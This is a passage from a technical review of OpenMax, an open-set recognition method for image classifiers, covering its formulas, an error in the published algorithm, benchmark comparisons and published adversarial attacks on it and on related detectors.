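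The theorem doesn't strictly justify this choice. It concerns the maxima of many samples, whereas OpenMax fits the curve to the 20 largest values of one sample. For values above a high threshold, a related theorem gives a different family, the generalised Pareto distributions. The Weibull curve in OpenMax also has a lower limit and no upper one, which is the form the theory gives for minima. The curve may still fit the distances well, but F is better read as a score between 0 and 1 than as a calibrated probability.

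OpenMax also simplifies by representing each class with a single average AV. If a class has two typical appearances with very different AVs, its MAV lies between them and may not be close to the AV of any real image. The distances used in the fit are then large, so OpenMax accepts a wide region around the MAV. Bendale and Boult suggest several averages per class as future work, although they expect AVs to vary much less with viewpoint than pixels do.

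### From distances to probabilities

For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by their logits and revises only the α highest. It measures the distance dᵢ from the input's AV to the MAV of each of these classes and looks up the outlier probability Fᵢ(dᵢ), or Fᵢ for short. Each class also has a rank weight rᵢ, which is 1 for the top class and falls in equal steps. When α = 10, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1. The revised logit of class i is

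ẑᵢ = zᵢ · (1 − rᵢFᵢ).

Lower-ranked classes keep their logits. OpenMax adds up everything it has removed and makes this the score of an extra class, "unknown", with index 0:

ẑ₀ = Σ zᵢrᵢFᵢ.

The total of all the scores is the same as before. An ordinary softmax over the n known classes and "unknown" then gives the probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(ẑᵢ) / (exp(ẑ₀) + exp(ẑ₁) + … + exp(ẑₙ)).

OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε. The threshold is for inputs such as an unfamiliar species of shark. Its AV may be too close to a known shark's MAV for the distance to show that the species is unknown, but its logits may all be low. The probabilities still add up to one, but the total now includes "unknown", so the probabilities of the known classes can add up to less than one.

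Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits (6, 3, 1), and OpenMax revises the top two classes with rank weights of 1 and 0.5. The image's AV is far from the MAV of class 1, which gives an outlier probability of 0.9, and moderately far from the MAV of class 2, which gives an outlier probability of 0.4.

| Class | Logit | Softmax probability | Amount removed | Revised logit | OpenMax probability |
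|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.947 | 6 × 1 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.047 | 3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Unknown | – | – | – | 6.0 | 0.963 |

Softmax would have labelled the image as class 1 with a confidence of 0.95. OpenMax rejects it with a probability of 0.96 for "unknown".

Class 2 now ranks above class 1, so OpenMax can also change which known class comes first. In an example from Bendale and Boult, softmax correctly labels a photograph of a police van with a probability of 0.65, but OpenMax labels it an ambulance with a probability of 0.45.

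OpenMax can reject even a typical image of a known class, because the unknown score is a sum over several classes. An AV at the MAV of its own class is usually far from the MAVs of other classes, so the outlier probabilities for those classes are close to 1. For example, suppose there are four classes with logits (6, 5, 5, 5), and OpenMax revises all of them with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If the outlier probability is 0 for the first class and 1 for the others, the first logit stays at 6, but the unknown score is 3.75 + 2.5 + 1.25 = 7.5, which is the highest score. This may explain a result in *VAEMax* (2024), which adapts OpenMax to detect new kinds of attack in network traffic. The system revises all of its five or six known classes, and it labelled all traffic as unknown until its designers added a factor that shrinks every revision.

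OpenMax also depends on the overall level of the logits, which training through softmax does not determine. Subtracting 10 from every class's constant term in the final layer changes the logits in the worked example to (−4, −7, −9). This leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and also the Euclidean distances, because the MAVs shift by the same amount. But reducing a negative logit by 90% raises it, here from −4 to −0.4. The unknown score becomes −5, and OpenMax now accepts the image as class 1 with a probability of 0.98. The method makes sense only if the logits it revises are positive, which is likely for the ten highest of a thousand but less certain with few classes.

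### An error in the printed formula

Line 3 of Bendale and Boult's Algorithm 2, which computes the fraction of each logit to keep, doesn't match their description. In the notation used here, it reads

1 − ((α − i)/α) · exp(−(‖x − τᵢ‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ),

where i is the rank of the class. The text calls for the Weibull cumulative probability of the distance between the input and the MAV, which grows with distance. The printed exponential shrinks with distance, because the formula lacks the "1 −" that would turn it into the cumulative probability. For the curve with τ = 10, λ = 4 and κ = 2, using d − τ as the distance term, the exponential is 0.37 at a distance of 14 and 0.02 at 18. Taken literally, the formula would penalise typical inputs and leave outliers almost untouched.

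The formula also has the shift parameter τᵢ in place of the MAV, and its rank weights start too low. When α = 2, (α − i)/α is 0.5 for the top class and 0 for the second, so OpenMax would never revise the second class. With the printed weights and the shrinking exponential, the logits in the worked example become (5.7, 3, 1), the unknown score is 0.3, and the probability of "unknown" is 0.004 instead of 0.96.

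Working code follows the text instead. Bendale and Boult's released package fits its curves with the LibMR library, and Hassen and Chan's OpenMax implementation in *OpenNet* uses the same library. Their code multiplies each logit it revises by 1 − rᵢFᵢ, where Fᵢ is LibMR's outlier score for the distance to the MAV and rᵢ is the rank weight (α + 1 − i)/α, which gives weights of 1 and 0.5 when α = 2. Unusually, it sets the logits of all lower-ranked classes to 0 instead of leaving them unchanged. *VAEMax* also multiplies each logit by one minus a weighted outlier score.

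The error appears in both the 2015 preprint and Bendale and Boult's 2016 conference version. Mahdavi and Carvalho copy the formula in their survey. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) correctly writes "WeibullCDF" but then incorrectly expands it into the shrinking exponential. *Advanced Vision Transformers and Open-Set Learning for Robust Mosquito Classification* (2024) gives the correct cumulative probability. Anyone who reimplements OpenMax from the paper alone should check that the unknown score rises as an input moves away from the MAVs.

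### Choosing the settings

Bendale and Boult tuned three settings on ImageNet, apart from the threshold ε:

- The *tail size* is the number of distances used to fit each Weibull curve. A larger tail includes more ordinary images, so the curve starts closer to the MAV and OpenMax rejects more of everything. Beyond 20, it caught more unknown and fooling images, but it also rejected so many genuine ones that overall performance fell.
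- The number of revised classes, α, worked best at 10. Smaller values did worse, and larger ones made almost no difference, probably because the logits further down the ranking are too small to matter.
- The distance measure was a weighted mix of Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Each measure did slightly worse alone. Cosine distance has a particular weakness, because multiplying an AV by ten leaves its angle unchanged, so an input can be extremely far from the MAV and still look typical.

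Hassen and Chan's version of the mixed distance divides the Euclidean distance by 200 and adds the cosine distance. Bendale and Boult also repeated the whole calculation for ten crops of each image, with separate MAVs and Weibull curves for each crop, and averaged the resulting probabilities.

Bendale and Boult recommend choosing the settings with training images and a sample of images from unknown classes. They did not use fooling images to select the threshold. OpenMax needs no unknown images to compute its MAVs and curves, but it needs some for tuning, and the best settings may depend on which ones the engineer has.

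Mahdavi and Carvalho identify a more basic limitation. Cross-entropy training doesn't explicitly pull a class's AVs towards their average, although neural collapse can have that effect on training images. Training also doesn't use the distance that OpenMax relies on. In a separate method, Hassen and Chan added a second loss that pulls each class together and pushes different classes apart.

*Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) instead trained the network with an explicit "unknown" class, using synthetic images that blend several known classes. This method, G-OpenMax, outperformed OpenMax on handwritten digits and symbols, but Mahdavi and Carvalho report no improvement on natural images, for which convincing blends are hard to generate.

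### The theorem about open space risk

For one class, Mahdavi and Carvalho write open space risk as a ratio,

R = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where f(x) is 1 if the classifier assigns x to the class and 0 otherwise. O is the open space, far from the training data, and S also includes the region around the class's training examples. R is therefore the share of the class's territory that lies in open space. For the endless cones of a softmax layer, it approaches 1 as one measures a larger and larger region.

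Bendale and Boult state in their Theorem 1 that a network with OpenMax is an open-set recognition function, meaning that it limits open space risk. The proof relies on a *compact abating probability*, which is a probability of class membership that falls as an input moves away from the training data in any direction. If a classifier accepts only inputs whose probability is above a threshold, the accepted region can't extend to infinity. The quantity 1 − Fⱼ falls in this way with distance from the MAV. Bendale and Boult then apply two theorems from their earlier work to conclude that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk.

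The last step requires the revised logits to be positive, a condition missing from the theorem. For example, an AV of (−100, −200, −300) can be so far from every MAV that all the outlier probabilities are 1. With rank weights of 1 and 0.5, the revised logits are then (0, −100, −300) and the unknown score is −200. OpenMax assigns the input to class 1 with near certainty, and moving further out in the same direction doesn't change this. When the revised logits are positive, the argument works because, far from the MAVs, the top class's whole logit moves to the unknown score.

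Even then, the guarantee applies only to the space of AVs, as Bendale and Boult state. The last hidden features can still move any distance along the directions that Zou and colleagues described without changing any logit, and so without changing the AV. Class regions that are bounded in the space of AVs can therefore be unbounded one layer earlier.

For adversarial examples, the theorem's more important omission is that it doesn't rule out a tiny change to a picture that moves its AV from one MAV to another. If two MAVs are 40 units apart and the network can magnify a change in pixels a hundredfold in the right direction, a change of length 0.4 could be enough. OpenMax would accept the altered image with a low outlier probability, and the theorem would still hold, because the AV is close to the training data of the wrong class. Limiting such errors requires a bound on how much the network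 magnifies small changes, and OpenMax doesn't alter that magnification.

### Why Bendale and Boult expected some robustness

Bendale and Boult argue that OpenMax is harder to fool because an attacker must not only raise one logit but also keep "the relative scores for the 999 other classes" close to the target class's pattern to avoid rejection. They expect this to shrink the space of successful adversarial images considerably, and hope that any image that meets all the constraints will also look like the target class to people.

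The example in the OpenMax paper is a hammerhead photograph altered so that AlexNet classifies it as a scuba diver. Softmax gives "scuba diver" a probability of 0.32. OpenMax gives "unknown" a probability of 0.49 and rejects the image. After a slight blur, OpenMax labels the image as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. This is only one image, and the attack was not designed to evade OpenMax. A simple threshold on softmax could also have rejected the image, since 0.32 is a low confidence.

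"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" acknowledges that OpenMax will fail when the target class is similar to the original, such as a great white shark rather than a scuba diver, because the mean activation vectors (MAVs) of the two classes are close together. According to the paper, OpenMax should reject most adversarial images if the original and target classes are random, but not if the attacker picks the closest pairs. An attacker who only wants a wrong label can pick a close pair, and ImageNet has many, including pairs among its more than one hundred dog breeds.

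For distant classes, the argument partly holds against attacks that ignore the other logits, but matching a thousand logits is easier than it sounds. OpenMax checks the overall distance to each MAV rather than each logit separately, so the attacker's logits can be as far from the target class's MAV as those of the class's own training images, nearly all of which have an outlier probability close to zero. The attacker can also adjust around 150,000 pixel values in a colour photograph. A white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the distance to a MAV as easily as that of a single logit, and later attacks on OpenMax do this.

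An attack may move an input close to the centre of a wrong class without aiming for it. Su and colleagues observed this "cluster leaping" under ordinary PGD. They studied networks with neural collapse and measured angles between features instead of distances between AVs, so AlexNet might behave differently. But the finding contradicts the assumption that an attack on the label will generally leave the rest of the pattern wrong for the new class.

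## Tests of OpenMax on unknown classes and fooling images

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. They used a publicly available AlexNet that had learned the thousand classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition and labelled about 57% of the validation images correctly. The test set had three parts:

- 50,000 validation images from the known classes.
- 15,000 images from about 360 classes that the 2010 competition had included and the 2012 one had dropped.
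- 15,000 of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, 15 for each known class.

OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network, a gain of 12.3 percentage points. It handled 3,450 more correctly than softmax with the best rejection threshold, a gain of 4.3 points.

Comparing OpenMax with thresholded softmax is more informative than comparing it with the plain network, which can't reject anything. The plain network got all 30,000 unknown and fooling images wrong and was right on only about 36% of the test set, slightly less than the 37.5% that a system would get by rejecting every image. Thresholded softmax was right on about 44% of the images and OpenMax on about 48%.

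Bendale and Boult preferred to report the *F-measure*, which correct rejections cannot inflate in this way. If T is the number of known images with the right label, W the number with a wrong label, and A the number of unknown or fooling images that the system accepts, then

F = 2T / (2T + W + A).

OpenMax scored 0.595. The plain network's accuracy implies a score of about 0.53. The *1-vs-set machine*, an older open-set method built on linear support vector machines, scored 0.407 on the same logits.

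Stricter settings, such as a tail size above 20, make OpenMax reject more genuine images. Some of those rejections do little harm, since OpenMax often rejects images that the network had mislabelled, especially pictures of several objects. In one example, a picture labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, also contains a jeep. OpenMax treated the picture as too unusual for an agama and gave the highest probability, only 0.26, to jeep. When Bendale and Boult cropped the picture around each object, OpenMax accepted both crops with the right labels.

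OpenMax failed to reject some unknown images from classes very close to a known class, and some others that only looked like a known class. Bendale and Boult expect it to miss most unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones.

### What the fooling images could test

OpenMax did particularly well on the fooling images, but Nguyen and colleagues had made these to raise the confidence of an ordinary softmax network. Bendale and Boult noticed that many fooling images had unusually low logits for large groups of classes, probably because lowering the other logits also raises a class's softmax probability. The procedure did not reward a normal pattern across all thousand logits, which OpenMax checks for. A harder test would evolve new images to maximise OpenMax's own output, but Bendale and Boult did not run one.

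The only evidence on adversarial images is the altered hammerhead shark image. Bendale and Boult left adversarial images out of their experiments because the result would depend mostly on which ones they chose to generate, and they knew of no meaningful distribution to sample from. They expected OpenMax to fail when the false label is a class similar to the true one.

An attacker picks the target class, so the most useful measure for adversarial images is the success rate for the easiest target, which can be measured without a distribution. The paper's reason for leaving these images out would make sense if they arrived at random. Despite leaving them out, the paper says its experiments analyse the rejection of "obvious errors from adversarial images".

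### Better training as a rival to OpenMax

AlexNet was far from the best classifier available even in 2016, and a better one might need less help with unknown classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues tested this idea in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) by measuring the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

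They trained networks in three ways on several small datasets and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC. Across a range of architectures on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Among the ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

They then improved the ordinary classifier without changing its output layer. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, most papers quoted an AUROC of 57.7% for thresholded softmax, a figure from networks trained for only 30 epochs. Training for 100 epochs raised it to 68.9%, and even longer training, more varied image augmentation and label smoothing raised it to 82.7%. ARPL+CS, the strongest specialised method they retrained, rose from a published 78.2% to 82.5% with the same improvements. On this dataset, much of the apparent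 progress over softmax came from comparing new methods with an undertrained network.

Vaze and colleagues also replaced the largest softmax probability with the largest logit as the familiarity score. The AUROC rose from 90.1% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 82.7% to 83.0% on TinyImageNet. They attribute the gain to the length of the feature vectors, which cross-entropy training increases much more for known images than for unknown ones. Unknown images therefore tend to have lower logits, and softmax partly cancels this difference.

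OpenMax wasn't one of the methods they retrained, so their results don't show directly how much of its advantage a better classifier would remove.

### OpenMax in recent comparisons

Van den Bergh and colleagues compared OpenMax with four other scores on the same trained networks. Two of these are the largest softmax probability and the largest logit. The third, PostMax, divides the largest logit by the length of the feature vector. The fourth, GHOST, records the average and spread of every feature for each class, then divides the largest logit by a measure of how far the image's features are from the predicted class's averages.

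Unlike the version in the 2016 paper, their OpenMax works on the features of the last hidden layer instead of the logits, and it uses only the cosine distance, which ignores the length of the vectors. They tuned its settings separately for each network, and on two of the three ImageNet tests the best tail size was 750, compared with Bendale and Boult's 20.

The table gives the AUROC for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The CIFAR tests used four known classes and 10 or 50 unknown ones. The ImageNet tests used a ResNet-50. The known and unknown classes are least alike in the first ImageNet test and most alike in the third.

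| Test | Largest softmax probability | OpenMax | Largest logit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 10 unknown classes | 93.7% | 94.5% | 96.6% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR, 50 unknown classes | 91.6% | 92.7% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet 1 | 95.3% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| ImageNet 2 | 80.1% | 83.4% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet 3 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 88.6% |

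OpenMax beats thresholded softmax by 0.8 to 3.4 points on four of the five tests, but has no advantage on the third ImageNet test. Scoring inputs by their largest logit, which has no settings to tune, does better than OpenMax on every test except the first ImageNet one, where it is 0.2 points behind. OpenMax also lowers accuracy on the known ImageNet classes by 0.3 or 0.4 points before any confidence threshold is applied, because it can change which class ranks first.

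A method can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at a strict threshold. When the system may accept only 1% of unknown images, thresholded softmax, OpenMax and GHOST all reject or mislabel most of the known images on the second and third ImageNet tests. They accept and correctly label 21.8%, 24.5% and 30.3% of known images, respectively, on the second test, and 21.4%, 20.9% and 20.1% on the third.

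Van den Bergh and colleagues also trained networks with an extra softmax output for "unknown", using real images from classes outside the known set. On the second ImageNet test, thresholding such a network's softmax probabilities for the known classes gave an AUROC of 84.5%, slightly better than OpenMax on the ordinary network, and GHOST raised this to 90.3%. So a softmax output layer can handle unknown classes at least as well as OpenMax if suitable training images are available.

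The ResNet-50 is an old design. Van den Bergh and colleagues repeated the second ImageNet test with a Swin transformer and found a broadly similar pattern, although all methods scored lower. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) used five ImageNet networks, including large transformers, and four collections of unknown images. Their COSTARR score compares an image with the average for its predicted class, using both its features and its features multiplied by the class's weights. The resulting similarity is then multiplied by the rescaled top logit.

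They scored each method by the share of known images that it accepts and labels correctly, averaged over all possible rates of accepting unknown ones. COSTARR beat thresholded softmax in all 20 combinations of network and unknown images, and PostMax beat it in 19. Thresholded softmax beat the largest logit in all 20, contrary to what the work of Vaze and colleagues suggests, so the ranking of simple scores evidently depends on the network and the test. With the transformer Hiera-H and a collection of unknown images chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes, the scores were 0.706 for the largest logit, 0.760 for softmax, 0.784 for PostMax and 0.812 for COSTARR.

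Some of the disagreement may come from faulty test sets. Vaze and colleagues introduced ImageNet collections of "unknown" images, and Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a finding that these collections overlap with the known classes by more than 40%. A method that accepts an overlapping image may be right, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

Rabinowitz and colleagues, including Boult, who helped to invent OpenMax, leave it out of their main comparison. They write that OpenMax and another early method "failed to produce algorithms much better than just using a good close-set classifier". Van den Bergh and colleagues' figures are largely consistent with this. OpenMax has kept its advantage over thresholded softmax in most tests, but the advantage is small, and newer scores usually do better. GHOST and COSTARR both still use OpenMax's idea of comparing an input with the average of correctly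 classified training images.

These results can't be compared directly with the 4.3 points from 2016, because none of them includes fooling images. OpenMax may have kept a larger advantage on fooling images.

They also provide little evidence about data other than photographs. Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, tried seven scores on brain recordings of epileptic seizures, including softmax, the largest logit, GHOST and COSTARR. For rare seizure types that the network had not trained on, an older distance measure had the best AUROC, at only 0.66, and the top scores differed by no more than the variation between training runs.

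### Unknown images that an attacker has altered

The unknown images in all of these benchmarks were chosen without regard to the detector, while an attacker looks for images that it wrongly accepts. If a detector accepts 1% of unknown images, an attacker who can try 1,000 of them should find about ten that pass unmodified. An attacker who can also use gradients can alter an image to raise whatever score the detector uses to measure familiarity.

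The ranking of methods could reverse under attack. Scoring inputs by their largest logit usually detects natural unknowns better than OpenMax does, but it would score Ozbulak and colleagues' altered photographs of an arctic fox as extremely familiar because their logits are enormous. OpenMax with a Euclidean distance might well reject these photographs, since their logits are far from those of any genuine image.

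In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked two detectors of unknown inputs. They took images outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes and used PGD to alter them so that a network would assign each one to a randomly chosen class. One detector, ODIN, thresholds the softmax confidence after dividing the logits by 1,000 and slightly adjusting the image. The other, a confidence-calibrated classifier, is trained to give every class equal probability on synthetic images near the edge of the training data. Each detector's threshold accepted 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 images.

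Without an attack, ODIN detected more than 78% of the images from every source. The calibrated classifier detected 83.5% of the images from ImageNet and 88.3% of the images from VOC12, another photo collection. The table shows how many altered images each detector accepted when each pixel value could change by up to 8 or 16 levels out of 255.

| Source of the unknown images | ODIN, 8 levels | ODIN, 16 levels | Calibrated, 8 levels | Calibrated, 16 levels |
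|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

ODIN fails almost completely on everything except noise. With a different network architecture, it also accepted nearly all of the altered noise images.

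The calibrated classifier may be less robust than it appears. Sehwag and colleagues found that the acceptance rate levelled off just below 50%, even when they put no limit on the changes. An attacker could then turn each picture into a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph, which the detector accepts 95% of the time, so the attack must have missed many images that would have passed. They suspect uninformative gradients, which would make this another case of gradient masking.

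Both detectors reject inputs with low softmax confidence rather than using OpenMax, so an attack that produces a confident wrong label defeats them with no extra effort. Against OpenMax, the attacker also has to bring the input's activation vector close to the target class's mean activation vector, which requires attacking the network's internal features, as LOTS does. The experiment shows that a good detection rate on ordinary unknown images can drop sharply under attack, but it doesn't measure how far OpenMax's rate would drop.

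Defences against ordinary adversarial examples gave only partial protection. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD with a limit of 8 levels produced its target class for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 test images, 44.9% of ImageNet pictures, 54.9% of VOC12 pictures and 87.9% of random noise images. Adversarial training makes the network's outputs more stable near the known images, but the ImageNet, VOC12 and noise images lie elsewhere. The attack was much less effective when its target was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, succeeding for no more than about 12% of images from any source.

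The limit on pixel changes is also somewhat artificial for unknown images. The limit keeps an adversarial example's correct label the same, but an unknown image has no correct label among the known classes, so an attacker may not care how much it changes. Sehwag and colleagues made custom signs that were not real traffic signs, with no limit on the changes inside the sign's outline. A recognition system classified the printed signs as the intended traffic sign 95.2% of the time. The researchers also attacked a commercial content-moderation service without access to its weights. With about 3,000 queries per attack on average, they got the service to classify 30 harmless images of digits, clothes and noise under each of its four objectionable categories, such as "explicit" and "drugs".

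*Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports that existing attacks easily fooled open-set classifiers, and that existing defences against adversarial examples didn't generalise to images from unknown classes. The paper proposes a network that removes noise from its internal features, learns to reconstruct a clean version of the image, and trains on an additional task that needs no labels. It reports that this network was effective on three datasets, both at detecting unknown classes and at resisting attacks. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) continues this work and also aims for noise-free features that generalise to unknown classes.

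Sehwag and colleagues tried a simpler defence. They added an eleventh "background" class to the network and included altered unknown images, labelled "background", in its adversarial training. After training with 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the success rate of attacks that started from other ImageNet pictures fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on one collection of unknown images also gave some protection against attacks that started from other collections. The network is still a softmax classifier, with one more output. Most of the improvement presumably comes from training on altered unknown images, since adversarial training on the known classes alone had left the network vulnerable.

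*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) tested six detectors of unfamiliar inputs under attack and adapted adversarial training to several detection mechanisms. The results were promising, but they showed a trade-off between robustness to altered unknown images and the ability to detect unaltered ones.

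## Attacks aimed at OpenMax's class averages

Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to be hard to fool because an attacker would have to match a whole pattern of logits. In 2017, Rozsa and colleagues tested this with an attack that matches such a pattern. Boult was one of those colleagues, so the group had no obvious reason to make OpenMax look weak.

### The LOTS attack

The attack is called LOTS, for "logits optimized targeting system". The attacker picks a target vector t, with one entry per class, and changes the image x until its activation vector f(x) comes close to t. The quantity to minimise is half the squared distance,

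½ ‖t − f(x)‖².

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of this quantity with respect to the pixels, scales it so that its largest entry is one brightness level out of 255, and subtracts it from the image. The attacker then rounds the pixels to whole brightness levels and checks the label. The attack stops as soon as the classifier gives the wanted label, however low its confidence, and fails if that takes more than 500 steps. LOTS moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient, whereas FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining face recognition, still uses LOTS and stresses this difference.

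Rozsa and colleagues tried two kinds of target. The first is a vector with 100 for the wanted class and −100 for every other class, so softmax would give the wanted class a probability near 1. They describe using this target as the traditional way to attack a softmax network. The second is the mean activation vector (MAV) of the wanted class, the average from which OpenMax measures distance.

They attacked GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network with a thousand classes, once with its softmax layer and once with OpenMax in its place. Their OpenMax used Bendale and Boult's settings, and they checked the implementation with them. There were 12 starting images:

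- Eight were photographs that both versions classified correctly, such as a bee, a marmot and a submarine.
- Two were fooling images by Nguyen and colleagues. Softmax labelled them "coral reef" and "coil".
- Two were random noise. Softmax labelled them "velvet" and "window screen".

Before the attack, OpenMax had already rejected the last four images. For each starting image, the attack targeted every label the image didn't already have, which meant 999 labels, or 1,000 if OpenMax had rejected the image.

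They used a *perceptual adversarial similarity score* to measure how visible the changes were. It aligns the original and altered images, so that a tiny shift or rotation doesn't count, then compares their structure, giving identical images a score of 1.

### Success with each target

The table gives the share of targets that the attack reached, as a range over the 12 starting images and as an average.

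| Target | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme vector | 99.0% to 100%, average 99.8% | 64.5% to 91.0%, average 79.9% |
| Class average (MAV) | 95.0% to 100%, average 98.3% | 94.7% to 100%, average 98.3% |

OpenMax stopped about a fifth of the attempts that used extreme targets, but no more than softmax did when the targets were class averages. The marmot was the hardest image to alter with extreme targets, and the attack reached 64.5% of its targets there, compared with 99.5% with class averages. The changes were also very small, and the average similarity score for the eight photographs was at least 0.988 in every condition.

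Rozsa and colleagues compared the two output layers with paired t-tests on the similarity scores, counting each failed attempt as 0. The difference was highly significant for extreme targets (p < 0.00001) but not for class averages (p = 0.741). The difference for extreme targets mostly reflects the failures, because the average scores of successful images differed by 0.014 at most. With about 12,000 pairs, the test would probably have detected any difference for class averages large enough to matter, although a high p-value doesn't prove that the two layers are equal.

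OpenMax does just as badly on noise and fooling images. It was designed to reject such inputs and had rejected all four, but LOTS with class averages made it accept them under 94.7% to 98.2% of the thousand labels.

### Why the class average is the better target

In the worked example with logits of (6, 3, 1), OpenMax rejects the image because its activation vector (AV) is far from the MAV of class 1, which gives an outlier probability of 0.9. Suppose an attack moves the AV towards this MAV until the outlier probability is 0.02. To keep the arithmetic simple, also suppose that the logits and the outlier probability for class 2 stay the same. OpenMax now removes 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 from the logit of class 1, instead of 5.4.

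| Class | Revised logit before | Probability before | Revised logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.004 | 5.88 | 0.958 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.026 | 2.4 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Unknown | 6.0 | 0.963 | 0.72 | 0.005 |

OpenMax accepts the image as class 1 with a probability of 0.96, slightly more than the 0.947 that softmax gave it originally. In practice, moving towards one MAV may take the AV away from another, but even if the outlier probability for class 2 rose from 0.4 to 1, class 1 would still get 0.97.

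An extreme target can move the AV away from the MAV. Suppose that the MAV of class 1 is (12, 8, 2), where the second logit is high because classes 1 and 2 look alike. The AV (6, 3, 1) is 7.9 away from it. Moving 5% of the way towards (100, −100, −100) gives roughly (10.7, −2.2, −4.1). The first logit is now much closer to its average, but the attack has also lowered the second, and the distance to the MAV has grown to 11.9. This greater distance makes OpenMax more likely to reject the image, even though softmax becomes more confident in class 1.

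With a thousand classes the mismatch is worse. Ordinary logits are small compared with 100, so about 99.9% of the squared distance to the extreme vector comes from the 999 classes that the attacker doesn't want. The attack therefore mostly lowers the logits of those classes, even though the logits of related classes ought to be high. It probably still works about 80% of the time because it stops at the first image that OpenMax accepts, and many images pass close enough to the right MAV on the way.

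By the published formula, an image that reached the extreme vector would get past OpenMax. If OpenMax revises the top ten classes and every outlier probability is 1, the wanted class ends up with a score of 0 and the next one with −10. The unknown score is 100 − 450 = −350, because nine of the ten logits are negative. The 20% of attempts that failed came from an attack that neither approached the MAVs nor got close enough to the extreme vector to exploit this flaw, so they are not evidence of a barrier around the known classes.

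### How far the 2017 result goes

The study used only eight photographs and one network, but the roughly 48,000 attempts gave very consistent results. It tested only targeted attacks. Causing any wrong label is easier, and even the extreme targets were enough to do that. OpenMax gave the marmot about 640 different wrong labels.

The attacks had no fixed limit on the size of the changes, so their success rates aren't comparable with accuracy at 8 levels out of 255, the usual limit for small colour photographs. A limit might reveal a difference between the two output layers, though the high similarity scores suggest that it would have to be very tight.

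A more serious gap is that Rozsa and colleagues didn't use a confidence threshold. They took whichever class had the highest probability, and rejected an image only if that class was "unknown". In one of their examples, OpenMax recognises a stingray with 92.2% confidence, then labels the altered version a goldfish with only 28.9%. Bendale and Boult's full method also rejects images whose confidence is below a threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected the altered image. An attacker could respond by running LOTS for more steps, which would be enough in the worked example, but Rozsa and colleagues didn't measure how much more visible the changes would become.

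The result in OpenMax's favour has the same gap. Images that have only just crossed a softmax boundary tend to have low confidence, so softmax with a threshold might have stopped many of the extreme-target attacks too. Mahdavi and Carvalho write in their summary of the study that OpenMax also outperforms thresholded softmax, but the 2017 experiments didn't compare the two.

An attacker may not need to know OpenMax's stored averages. Rozsa and colleagues conjecture that averaging the AVs of several correctly classified images of the target class would work about as well. They didn't test this conjecture, but it is plausible because OpenMax doesn't require an exact match.

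### Distance as the only test

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, had already used the attack on systems that rely entirely on distance. Many face recognition systems store the average features of several photographs of a person and accept a new photograph if its features are close enough to that average. The experiment compared two such systems, one using Euclidean distance and the other cosine distance, with the softmax network from which they took their features. Twelve people, six of whom were in the dataset, tried to pass as each of its 2,622 identities other than their own.

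The attacks succeeded against the softmax network about 98% of the time, failing on roughly the same few identities. They succeeded every time against both distance-based systems, with less visible changes. Of those two systems, the one using cosine distance was more accurate on ordinary photographs but also easier to fool.

This comparison depends on the threshold, which would accept one in a thousand impostors who made no changes. A stricter threshold would require larger changes. An attack on OpenMax must also meet more conditions than an attack on these systems, because the target class must have the highest score and the input's features must be close to that class's average. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that comparing features with a class average is enough by itself to make a system robust.

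Comparing an image's features with class averages may help against attackers who ignore that comparison. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 rejection scores, not including OpenMax, against attacks that targeted only the underlying classifier. They describe only two of the scores as even partially robust, and both measure how far an image's features are from class averages. OpenMax's results with extreme targets fit this pattern.

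### Ordinary attacks and adversarially trained features

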